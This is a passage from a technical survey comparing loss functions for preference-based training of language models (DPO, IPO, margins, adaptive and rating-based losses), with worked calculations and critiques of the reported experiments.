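Here h is the change in the policy's log-odds since the start of training. DPO's reward gap is β × h, so IPO's target gap is always one half in those units. If A and B start out equally likely and A always wins, the trained policy gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so β again controls the policy.

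Azar and colleagues tested this on three possible responses and three labels, in which one response beat the other two. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave the winner nearly all the probability at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting policy when β was high. DPO also drove down towards zero the probability of a response that had never won. Such responses are common in language data, where most responses appear only once or twice. These were small demonstrations, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

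Even with IPO's finite target, probability can move to responses that nobody compared, because h depends only on the odds within each pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO, like DPO, can fail badly when the data don't cover all the responses the policy might give. A policy can fit the comparisons as well as possible and still score minus infinity on the penalised objective that RLHF maximises.

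### Curvature and the quality of the policy

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) proves a bound that compares the log loss with the squared loss for methods like DPO. The bound depends on the loss's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes. Near its minimum, a loss with curvature c rises by about (c/2) × e² when the gap between two rewards is wrong by e, so if the loss is nearly flat, a large error in the gap barely raises it.

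The curvature of the log loss at a gap of Δ is σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). A lemma in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that this never exceeds 1/4, its value at a gap of zero. At a gap of 5, it is 0.0066. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. Suppose training ends with the loss on a pair 0.001 above its minimum. Under the squared loss, the gap is then wrong by about 0.03. Under the log loss, it is wrong by about 0.09 if the right gap is 0, and by about 0.55 if the right gap is 5.

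Agarwal and colleagues compare the trained policy π with a target policy π*, the one that minimises the expected loss on every pair. Averaged over prompts, their bound is

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (exp(R)/2) × Cε/c.

Here ε is how far the final loss is above its minimum, and c is the loss's curvature. R is the limit on how large the gaps can get, measured as changes in log-odds like h above. C measures how poorly the data cover the responses that π* would give. The log loss does badly because it lets the gaps grow, which raises R and lowers c.

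The bound is on the distance to π*, which differs between losses. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the log loss has the right target, which is the best policy under a KL penalty. The squared loss has the right target only if the probability of a choice rises linearly with the reward gap, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic. Their theorem shows that training gets closer to the squared loss's target, but a developer still has to judge whether that target is good.

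They tested the losses on summaries of Reddit posts, using a language model with 770 million parameters already trained on human-written summaries. A larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared the trained policy's summaries with those of the starting policy. With the log loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it peaked at about the same time and then stayed roughly level.

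The collapse came with very large changes in probability. By the end of training with the log loss, the policy had shifted the log-odds between the two summaries in a pair by about 73 on average, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 10³¹. With the squared loss, the average shift was about 4.7, a factor of roughly 100. The log loss also made the policy much less likely to write either summary. The loss kept improving because the probability of the rejected summary fell faster than that of the preferred one.

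Agarwal and colleagues reported the log loss at β = 0.1 and the squared loss at β = 0.5, and a smaller β allows larger shifts. But the choice of β probably doesn't explain the collapse, because 0.1 was the best of the three values they tried for the log loss, and the squared loss did about equally well at all three. The experiment is good evidence that a finite target makes DPO-style training more stable. It is weaker evidence about separate reward models, whose scores don't have to add up to one, so the gaps between them can be very large without making any response less likely.

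### Does a margin restore the guarantee?

Mohri and Zhong judge the shape of a loss by its consistency, meaning whether minimizing the loss also minimizes the number of misordered pairs. Older consistency results assumed a model that could represent any scoring function. Mohri and Zhong instead assume that for any positive gap, however small, there is some pair of responses whose scores differ by no more than that gap under every network being considered. They argue that language models satisfy this assumption because they are continuous, so nearly identical responses get nearly identical scores.

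Their proof needs only one such pair. Suppose everyone prefers B to A, but no network in the family can make the gap larger than 0.01. A network that scores every response zero has a log loss of 0.6931, and the best possible network has a loss of about 0.6881. The zero network is therefore within 0.005 of the minimum. But it ties A and B, and a tie counts as an error in the proof, so its error rate on this dataset is 100%, while the best network's is 0%. Choosing pairs that are harder to separate makes the difference in loss arbitrarily small without changing the difference in error. So no guarantee that covers all datasets can put an upper limit below 100% on the error rate. The argument works for any continuous loss that never rises as the gap grows, including the hinge.

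This is a worst-case result. The same paper also proves that driving the log loss to zero gives the right order if the dataset is finite, its labels never contradict one another, and the network can rank every pair correctly and scale up its outputs. Each misordered pair adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so with 80,000 pairs, an average loss below about 0.000009 would mean that no pair is misordered. Human labels contradict one another too often for a loss that low to be a sensible goal.

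To restore a guarantee, Mohri and Zhong first require every pair to have a gap of at least γ. For the log loss, the excess error is then at most the excess loss divided by γ. A continuous network can't generally meet this requirement. If the preferred response changes as the prompt gradually changes, the gap has to pass through zero on the way. They therefore build the margin into the loss by replacing Δ with Δ − γ, so that a pair needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. Writing Φ for the original loss, and leaving out terms that vanish in simple cases, the new bound is

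excess ranking error ≤ (excess loss) / Φ(−γ) + A.

Φ(−γ) is the least that a misordered pair can now cost. The remainder A is large when the network can't comfortably achieve the margin.

The remainder weakens the case that a margin is necessary. For the pair in the proof, with a margin of 1, A is about 0.994, so the bound still allows almost any error rate. The same reasoning gives a bound without a margin, because a misordered pair already has a loss of at least 0.69. A margin of 1 raises that minimum to 1.31, but it also raises the remainder. If the network can separate a pair by at most 3, A rises from 0.07 to 0.10. A margin is therefore a trade-off, and the theory does not show that every developer should add one.

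A margin also changes what the rewards mean. If 73% of people prefer A, adding a margin of 1 raises the reward gap that minimizes the log loss from 0.99 to 1.64. A developer who applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the new gap would predict that 84% of people prefer A. With the exponential loss, a margin only multiplies the loss by a constant, so it doesn't change the gap.

### Ranking the losses by their tails

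Mohri and Zhong then rank losses by how steeply they rise for misranked pairs. They assume that a network's gaps can't exceed K and that the margin γ is larger than K, so even a perfect ranking has some loss. The ratio Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ) is the fraction of the worst-case penalty that remains. With K = 1 and γ = 3, it is 0.75 for the hinge, 0.70 for the log loss, 0.56 for the squared hinge and 0.42 for the cubic hinge. A lower ratio gives a tighter bound, so they rank the cubic hinge first, then the squared losses, then the log loss.

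The network in this calculation may have ordered every pair correctly. The ratio describes how much we can tell about the order from the value of the loss, so a lower ratio doesn't mean fewer mistakes. The cubic hinge looks good in theory because it rises steeply, but the same steepness makes it push hard on mislabelled pairs.

In an experiment on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a margin of 1, the final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO's log loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. This matches the predicted order. But if these labels are as noisy as the InstructGPT contractors' choices, the 99.7% probably reflects how completely the network fitted the labels, including the wrong ones. That accuracy is weak evidence that the network would rank new pairs better.

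### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

One objection to the theorem is that a network's failure to separate two nearly identical responses may not matter. If two answers differ only in a synonym, giving them the same reward does no harm, because the policy will produce both about equally often and users will be equally happy with either.

Mohri and Zhong accept part of this point. They argue that requiring a fixed margin between synonyms makes a network learn differences that don't exist, and they propose a version of DPO, SA-DPO, in which the margin grows with the distance between the responses. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(DPO's reward gap − τ × distance), where τ sets the overall size of the margins. The distance can be measured with a model that represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers, or by counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other.

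SA-DPO did better than ordinary DPO and SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and makes no reference to the starting policy. The table shows the share of test pairs each method ordered correctly.

| Model and test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, dissimilar responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, hardest fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
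| Qwen2.5-7B, dissimilar responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The Qwen model trained with SA-DPO also won 58.5% of direct comparisons with the one trained with DPO. The judge was PairRM, a model trained to pick the better of two answers, so this is a modest improvement by one automated standard. The comparison did not include the cubic hinge, the loss that ranks highest in Mohri and Zhong's theory.

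Another of their experiments fits poorly with their explanation. They trained on 100 pairs of responses that had the same meaning but slightly different wording. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, which they present as stable convergence. But the average gap between rewards was about 1.7 under DPO and 6.3 under SA-DPO. If the responses are interchangeable, the gap should be close to zero, and SA-DPO ended up much further from zero than DPO did.

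The objection also fails for pairs that look alike but differ greatly in quality. Suppose a correct program and a near-copy with one fatal error get almost the same reward. If they start out equally likely, the policy will give users the broken one about half the time. Scaling the margin to the distance between responses requires the least separation for these pairs. Mohri and Zhong recommend edit distance for code, so that small syntax errors are penalized less than complete fabrications, but a single wrong character can make a program useless. The margin should depend on how much better one response is than the other. They could approximate this with the reward gap from a stronger model, or developers can take it from human ratings.

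The ordinary log loss already neglects such pairs because, as Xie and colleagues found, it produces weaker updates when two responses have similar internal representations. Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's log loss by

weight = (recent average distance between representations) / (distance for this pair).

A pair half as far apart as the running average gets double weight. The distance comes from numbers the network has already computed, so the correction adds almost no computation. Without the running average, average accuracy on the RewardBench test set fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% achieved with the unmodified log loss.

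They trained two base models, with about 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each. In these four settings, NormBT raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Accuracy improved mostly on pairs with similar representations, as the explanation predicts. It fell in some other categories, including by 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety in one setting. When the reward models picked the best of up to 402 responses to a prompt, a larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses picked by models trained with NormBT.

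NormBT changes which pairs have more influence when the network can't fit them all, and how quickly the network learns each one. It doesn't change the gap at which any single pair would settle, because the weight multiplies the pushes toward a larger and a smaller gap equally, whereas a margin does change that gap.

SA-DPO requires a smaller reward gap on similar pairs, while NormBT gives those pairs more weight. Both improved on their baselines, but they were tested on different data and with different kinds of model, so the results don't show which approach is better. Xie and colleagues assume carefully chosen data, in which a small distance often reflects a subtle but real difference. If annotators were simply guessing between two equivalent answers, NormBT would amplify the noise. A developer can check by having several people relabel a sample of the most similar pairs, and the extra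 weight is justified if they mostly agree.

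## Making the loss reflect how strongly people prefer

An annotator who picks response A over response B may find A slightly clearer or may think B is dangerous, but the label is the same either way. The log loss infers the strength of a preference from how often people agree, but most pairs get only one label, so agreement usually can't be measured. Hong and colleagues try to estimate the strength during training. Others ask annotators for it or build it into the form of the reward.

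### Deriving the adaptive loss

Hong and colleagues start by treating the loss as a worst case over two probabilities, q and 1 − q. The probability q multiplies −Δ, the amount by which the rejected response outscores the preferred one, and 1 − q multiplies zero. The loss for one comparison is the largest value of

−qΔ − τ₀ × KL(q), subject to KL(q) ≤ ρ₀.

Here KL(q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two probabilities from an even split. It is zero at q = 0.5 and reaches log 2, about 0.69, at q = 0 and q = 1. The developer chooses τ₀ and ρ₀. The approach comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well under the worst distribution close to the observed one.

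Without the constraint, and with τ₀ = 1, the expression is largest at q = σ(−Δ), where it equals −log σ(Δ) − log 2, the log loss minus a constant. Its slope with respect to Δ is −q, so the best q is also how strongly the loss pushes the gap Δ upward. The log loss flattens at large gaps because q can shrink towards zero. The constraint prevents this by keeping q within a range, such as 0.14 to 0.86 when ρ₀ = 0.29.

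To handle the constraint, Hong and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on exceeding the limit. Since λ multiplies KL(q) just as τ₀ does, they combine the two into τ = τ₀ + λ. The maximum is now at q = σ(−Δ/τ), and substituting this back and dropping a constant gives

loss = the smallest value, over all τ ≥ τ₀, of −τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ, where ρ = ρ₀ − log 2.

The multiplier is now a separate scale, τ, for each pair. At τ = 1, the loss is the log loss plus a constant. At a larger τ, the reward gap Δ must be wider to give the same value of σ(Δ/τ). Hong and colleagues also cap τ at τmax, because otherwise the best τ would be infinite for pairs on which people mostly agree.

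During training, the algorithm starts each pair at τ = 1 and takes three to five Newton steps, each sized by dividing the slope of the loss in τ by its curvature. It keeps the result between τ₀ and τmax, then holds τ fixed while it takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward model. The loss is convex in τ, so a few steps are enough and add very little computation. The developer discards the scales before training the policy.

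### From agreement to gaps

Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B. For any fixed τ, the opposing pushes balance at a gap of τ × log(p/(1 − p)), which is τ times the gap under the log loss. Substituting this gap into the average loss leaves

(H(p) + ρ) × τ, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy H(p) measures disagreement, ranging from zero when everyone agrees to 0.69 when people are evenly split. The expression is linear in τ, so the best τ is always at one end of its range. It is τ₀ when H(p) is above −ρ and τmax when H(p) is below it.

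With ρ = −0.4 and τ limited to between 0.1 and 5, when 90% of people prefer A, the entropy is 0.33, so τ is 5 and the reward gap rises from 2.20 to 10.99. When 60% prefer A, the entropy is 0.67, so τ is 0.1 and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.04. If β = 1 and the two responses start out equally likely, the trained policy favours A by 59,049 to 1 in the 90% case, instead of 9 to 1, and by 1.04 to 1 in the 60% case, instead of 1.5 to 1.

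The best scale switches from one end of its range to the other at 86.3% agreement, so one more person in a hundred agreeing can multiply the gap by about 50. Hong and colleagues also propose a quadratic variant, which replaces ρτ with ρ₀τ² − τ log 2 and needs no upper limit. Its best scale is (log 2 − H(p))/(2ρ₀) or τ₀, whichever is larger, so the gap grows smoothly with agreement. The table compares the gaps, with ρ₀ = 0.1 for the quadratic variant.

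| Share who prefer A | Log loss | Adaptive loss | Quadratic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 86% | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2.62 |
| 87% | 1.90 | 9.50 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10.99 | 4.04 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 22.98 | 14.64 |

The developer sets the threshold through ρ₀. The InstructGPT contractors' rate of agreement roughly suggests that annotators choose the better response about 84% of the time. If so, a threshold of 86.3% would shrink the gap on a typical pair. The best settings in Hong and colleagues' language experiments gave lower thresholds of about 72% for summaries and 66% for dialogue.

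### What sets the scale during training

The algorithm has no access to p. For each comparison it has one label and the reward model's current gap Δ, and it picks the τ that minimises the loss for that comparison alone. With the settings above, this τ is |Δ|/1.84, kept between 0.1 and 5, so the scale depends on how far apart the reward model already scores the two responses.

The resulting push on a correctly ranked pair is nearly constant, staying at 0.14 for all gaps between about 0.2 and 9.2. The log loss's push fades as the gap widens, so the adaptive loss pushes less than the log loss on gaps below 1.84 and more on larger ones.

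Disagreement still has an effect when similar pairs get opposing labels. In the range where the push is constant, a label that agrees with the reward model widens the gap with a strength of 0.14, and a label that contradicts it narrows the gap with a strength of 0.86. The gap therefore keeps growing only if more than 86% of the labels agree, which gives the threshold in the proposition without any estimate of p. But if a pair is unlike any other in the data, no opposing labels offset its one label, so the gap widens even if most people would have chosen the other response.

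### When sharper rewards are useful

Sharpening the rewards has a drawback even in the ideal case, where the Bradley–Terry model holds. The true reward gaps are then 2.20 for the 90% pair and 0.41 for the 60% pair. The table shows the policy's average true reward in this case, relative to the worse response in each pair.

| Training | 90% pair | 60% pair |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, β = 1 | 1.98 | 0.24 |
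| Adaptive loss, β = 1 | 2.20 | 0.21 |
| Log loss, β = 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.36 |

Lowering β gives the same benefit on the clear pair and a higher reward on the close one. The adaptive loss is better only if the policy should not act on small gaps. That is plausible if small gaps are mostly labelling noise, or if the choice is a matter of taste and the developer wants to keep the starting policy's variety. The adaptive loss does harm if the 60% majority is right about something that annotators find hard to judge, such as a subtle factual error.

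The large gaps raise a different problem, because how widely people agree on a preference is a poor measure of how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two corrections that nearly everyone would prefer. One fixes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. The log loss gives them about the same reward gap. The adaptive loss would multiply both gaps by the same factor, so fixing the spelling would still count for as much as fixing the medical advice.

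### Results on simulated robots

Hong and colleagues tested the loss on three simulated robots with small reward networks, averaging the results over ten random seeds. They used the simulator's true reward to label comparisons between single steps of movement. A robot's return is the sum of its rewards over many steps, so changing the gaps between reward values can change which behaviour has the highest return, even if the ranking of single steps stays the same. The table shows the policy's true return, first with settings chosen by return, and then with settings chosen by the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

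| Robot | Chosen by return: log loss | Chosen by return: adaptive | Chosen by accuracy: log loss | Chosen by accuracy: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

The adaptive loss did better in every comparison. Hong and colleagues also conclude that it makes accuracy a more reliable guide to how well the policy performs, but the evidence for this is mixed. On Hopper, choosing by accuracy instead of by return lowered the return by 33% with the adaptive loss and 44% with the log loss, but on Ant the reductions were almost equal, at 5.3% and 5.7%. When the labels compared segments of 25 steps, the adaptive loss still did better on all three robots, by 4% to 16% when chosen by return. With these segments, however, choosing by accuracy on HalfCheetah lowered the return by 3%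 with the adaptive loss and only 0.4% with the log loss.

Some of the adaptive loss's gain may come from a wider search over settings. The researchers tuned the same settings as for the log loss but also tried two values of τmax and three of ρ₀, so they could pick the best result from six times as many combinations.

These experiments do not test the explanation based on disagreement, because the simulator always labelled the step with the higher true reward as better, so p was always 0 or 1. Even so, on Ant about 60% of the scales reached the upper limit, about 10% fell to the lower one, and the average scale rose with the true reward gap. The formula for τ predicts this if the reward model's own gaps roughly follow the true ones.

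The gains on Ant and Hopper can't come from stronger gradients at large gaps either. The best runs on both robots used τmax = 1 and ρ₀ = 0.1, which give the adaptive loss the same gradient as the log loss for any gap above 0.94. Below that, its gradient is smaller for correctly ranked pairs (0.28 instead of 0.38 at a gap of 0.5) and a little larger for slightly misranked pairs. On these two robots, the benefit seems to have come from how the loss treats close pairs, whereas Hong and colleagues' main complaint about the log loss was that it limits large gaps.

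### Results on language models

For language tasks, Hong and colleagues put the adaptive loss into DPO and trained Meta's Llama-2 7B language model to summarise Reddit posts and reply to single messages. Here τ replaces 1/β, so each pair in effect gets its own β. In the best summarisation run, β could vary from 0.25 for clear preferences to 10 for ambiguous ones.

Claude 3, a language model from Anthropic, compared each trained policy's output with that of the starting policy. A response counted as a win only if Claude preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. Adaptive DPO had a higher best win rate than DPO, IPO and the hinge-loss method SLiC-HF on both tasks. It also clearly beat DPO when the researchers chose models by their accuracy on preference pairs. This result matters to developers who cannot afford to have every candidate model judged.

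The summarisation data included annotators' confidence on a four-point scale. The average τ rose only slightly with confidence, staying between roughly 3.0 and 3.6 in a possible range of 0.1 to 4. In one pair with a τ of 4, the rejected summary repeated the word "obnoxiously" over and over. In a pair with a τ of 0.1, both summaries described the same worry in almost the same words.

Each language result comes from a single training run. On dialogue, the quadratic variant won 56.0% of comparisons with the starting policy and ordinary DPO won 53.4%. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues used Claude 2 as the judge in their June 2024 preprint. The version published at the NeurIPS conference switched to Claude 3 but added no new baselines.

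None of the language experiments trained a separate reward model, so they show little about the standard form of RLHF. Hong and colleagues also did not measure overoptimisation, the easiest place to test for a link to their closing claim about risk. A loss that keeps widening large gaps could make overoptimisation worse if some of those gaps are wrong.

### Asking people how much better a response is

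Whitfill and Slocum argue that better losses cannot make up for the missing information. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while another makes small improvements worth 0.2 units each on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable. The labels would be the same if the medical correction were worth only 0.1 units, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases from them.

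The theorem treats each label as a fixed fact about which response is better, but under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses can be inferred from how often people choose each one. This avoids the problem only if that frequency reflects what the developer cares about, and the spelling example suggests that it often doesn't.

Their alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They fit the reward model by minimising (Δ − w)², where w is the stated amount divided by the annotator's standard deviation to put people on a common scale. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and annotators reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. One high value, 6.34, was for replacing a response that consisted only of the error message "#NAME?" with a full answer about data structures. A low value,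 0.13, was for replacing an accurate explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal one that was also accurate.

A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained with DPO on the choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal, but the new method has an advantage in this comparison because it minimises the same kind of error that the test measures. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Nobody actually paid the stated amounts, so they may differ from what people would really pay.

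They also found that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That inference is weak because the model assumes logistic noise when people choose within a given pair, but assumes nothing about how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

### Margins from ratings and from comparisons of comparisons

A developer who has ratings can use them to set a separate margin m for each pair, with the loss −log σ(Δ − m). *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for Llama 2, using annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred response was. The margin improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs of clearly different quality. Wang and colleagues, who ran a matched comparison of ratings and preferences,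 instead multiply the log loss by m. This gives strong preferences more influence but, like NormBT's weights, does not change the gap at which a pair settles.

Ratings are often inconsistent, since two people who agree on the better response may still give it different scores. Chittepu and colleagues therefore propose showing annotators two preferences and asking which is stronger. If A is better than B by more than C is better than D, the current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

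−log σ(Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)).

During each update, the algorithm treats Δ(C, D) as a constant. Otherwise it could lower the loss by shrinking that gap or even reversing the order of C and D. The researchers also limit the margin to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly changing copy of the policy, because early versions of the training were unstable. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does not cover this kind of label, because such labels compare the size of improvements on different prompts.

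In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. They used the scores only to determine which preference in each pair was stronger. In the "balanced" version, each preference served equally often as the stronger one, while the "random" version paired preferences at random. The table gives accuracy on test pairs, the win rate against ordinary DPO as scored by a larger reward model, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

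| Method | Accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Comparisons of preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Comparisons of preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The balanced version was by far the most accurate, but the random version produced better responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced version gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. Random pairing favours strong preferences because only the stronger one in each pair gets an update. A preference stronger than 90% of the others gets about nine times as many updates as one stronger than 10%. The random version therefore combines a margin with extra weight for strong preferences,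 and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

Its advantage over margins taken directly from the scores was small on the reward model's test, and the confidence intervals overlapped. That reward model had also trained on UltraFeedback. The advantage was larger when OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini supplied the comparisons for a sample of 5,000 preferences, with a win rate of 62.2% compared with 56.9% for the score-based margins. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people find it natural to compare two preferences, but these experiments used no human annotators.

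### Larger margins for harder pairs

Rating-based margins are largest when one response is clearly better. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, do the opposite and demand a larger margin when the reward model finds two responses hard to tell apart. For every preferred response i and every rejected response j in a batch, they calculate a cost:

cost = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

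The similarity comes from the network's internal representations. Setting γ to 0.5 worked best. The method then matches the preferred responses to the rejected ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching between two sets of items with the lowest total cost. Each pair's margin is the part of that total that comes from matching its preferred response.

With a language model of about 2 billion parameters and 40,000 comparisons, Li and colleagues' margins raised average accuracy on RewardBench to 74.1%, from 64.5% with the log loss and 66.1% with a fixed margin of 1. They took the baseline figures from earlier work, so differences in training could explain part of the gain. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, they ran the baselines themselves, and average accuracy on three other test sets was 76.2%, against 72.4% with the log loss. They also used a reward model trained with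 these margins to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for one trained with an established public reward model.

The method has a theoretical weakness because most of the responses it matches belong to different prompts, whose relative reward levels are arbitrary. This makes rᵢ − rⱼ partly arbitrary too. The scale of the margins is also unclear. In the published formula, each of N responses has a weight of 1/N, so no margin can exceed 1/N, which is 0.016 for a batch of 64. A simpler version that adds up the costs without weights trained nearly as well, even though its margins would be thousands of times larger. The published formulas probably leave out a rescaling step, so a developer should check the size of the margins in the code.

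Li and colleagues' method and the adaptive loss treat close pairs in opposite ways, and each improved on the log loss in its own tests. As with NormBT, extra pressure on close pairs helps only if people would agree on which response is better.

### Rewards as distributions of scores

The methods so far all give each response a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. These come from the language model's probabilities for the digits, so the network needs no new output layer. The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the choices people made. If scores are continuous and every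 response has a Gumbel distribution with the same scale, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The spread of a response's score distribution can show uncertainty, and two peaks can show that annotators are divided. When a later stage needs a single reward, the researchers use the average score. The gap between two responses' rewards can then never exceed 8, even if everyone prefers the same response.

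But the choices alone do not determine these averages. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The loss is at its minimum if B always scores 5 and A scores 6 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%. A's average score is then 4, below B's, even though most people prefer A. The loss is equally low if A scores 9 or 4 with the same probabilities, which puts its average at 7. A trained network may avoid such odd solutions, but the loss doesn't rule them out.

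Labeling the quality of each response can narrow the range of scores a model may assign. The researchers marked responses as bad, normal or good and trained the model to put its probability on scores of 1–3 for bad responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. A strict version of this rule provides no incentive to separate two responses further once each is in its own range, so they widened the target region to restore that incentive. On RewardBench, the labels reduced the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%.

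With the same 32-billion-parameter network, replacing the new loss with the log loss lowered test-set results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. In a separate test on role-play conversations, the new loss scored 64.3 overall without quality labels and 65.4 with them, while a log loss with a margin scored 64.2. Much of the benefit over a simple margin therefore came from the extra labels. The tests covered ranking and selecting responses, but not training a policy.

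### Fitting scores or differences

If annotators give each response a numerical score, a developer can fit the scores directly or fit the differences between responses to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare these two options for squared losses in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and an offset that depends only on the prompt. An offset arises, for example, when raters give high scores to every answer to an easy question.

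Suppose two answers to an easy question have 50 and 100 words and score 8 and 9, while two answers to a hard question have 200 and 250 words and score 3 and 4. For each question, the answer with 50 more words scores one point higher. But a straight line fitted to all four scores falls by 1.4 points for every 50 words, because the hard question has longer answers and lower scores. A policy that followed this line would choose the worse answer to each question. Fitting the differences between answers to the same question removes the offset between questions and recovers the right slope.

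Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for a finite set of candidate reward functions. Their error bound for fitting scores includes a term for the offset that more data cannot remove, while their bound for fitting differences has no such term. Fitting differences also makes better use of repeated answers to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, a term that depends on the range of the scores shrinks in proportion to the 8,000 responses instead of the 1,000 prompts. Fitting all the differences is no slower than fitting scores, since it is equivalent to subtracting each prompt's average error before squaring.

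For linear reward models, choosing between fitting scores and fitting differences involves a trade-off between bias and variance, so neither method is always better. Offsets can bias the fit to scores. Fitting differences avoids this bias but can be more sensitive to noise when responses to the same prompt rarely differ in the features that matter. For example, if only 2% of responses contain a citation, about 4% of pairs can help estimate a citation's value. Lee and colleagues confirmed the trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. With no offset, fitting scores gave lower regret whenever informative pairs were available but uncommon. As the offset grew, fitting differences became better.

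They also trained linear reward models on a language model's internal representations of responses to 800 prompts, taking the true scores from each of three existing reward models in turn. Fitting differences gave lower regret for all three when each prompt had 64 or more scored responses, and the reduction ranged from 10% to 24% with 512. Few human datasets have that many responses per prompt, so the result applies mainly when a program or another model does the scoring.

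Taking differences between scores removes the prompt's offset but keeps the size of each improvement, so a medical correction can still count for more than a spelling fix if it raises the score by more. Binary comparisons also cancel the offset but don't record the size of the improvement. Lee and colleagues' theorems require numerical scores and don't establish whether a similar trade-off holds for the log loss under the Bradley–Terry model.

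## Fitting one reward to many people and to imperfect choices

The log loss recovers the true reward gaps if every annotator chooses according to the same Bradley–Terry model. Real annotators violate this assumption because they want different things and overlook differences they would care about if they noticed them. The loss still has a minimum, and the reward model still gives every response a score, so training can run smoothly even though the assumption is false.

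### Why the fitted order follows average win rates

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair and uses the log loss to fit a separate reward to each response.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
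| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two responses, but response B has a higher average win rate than A and gets a higher reward. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 95% of the time.

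The gradient explains this. Each comparison pushes a response's reward up or down by the difference between the observed result and the predicted one. At the minimum these pushes cancel, so for every response

average predicted win rate = average observed win rate.

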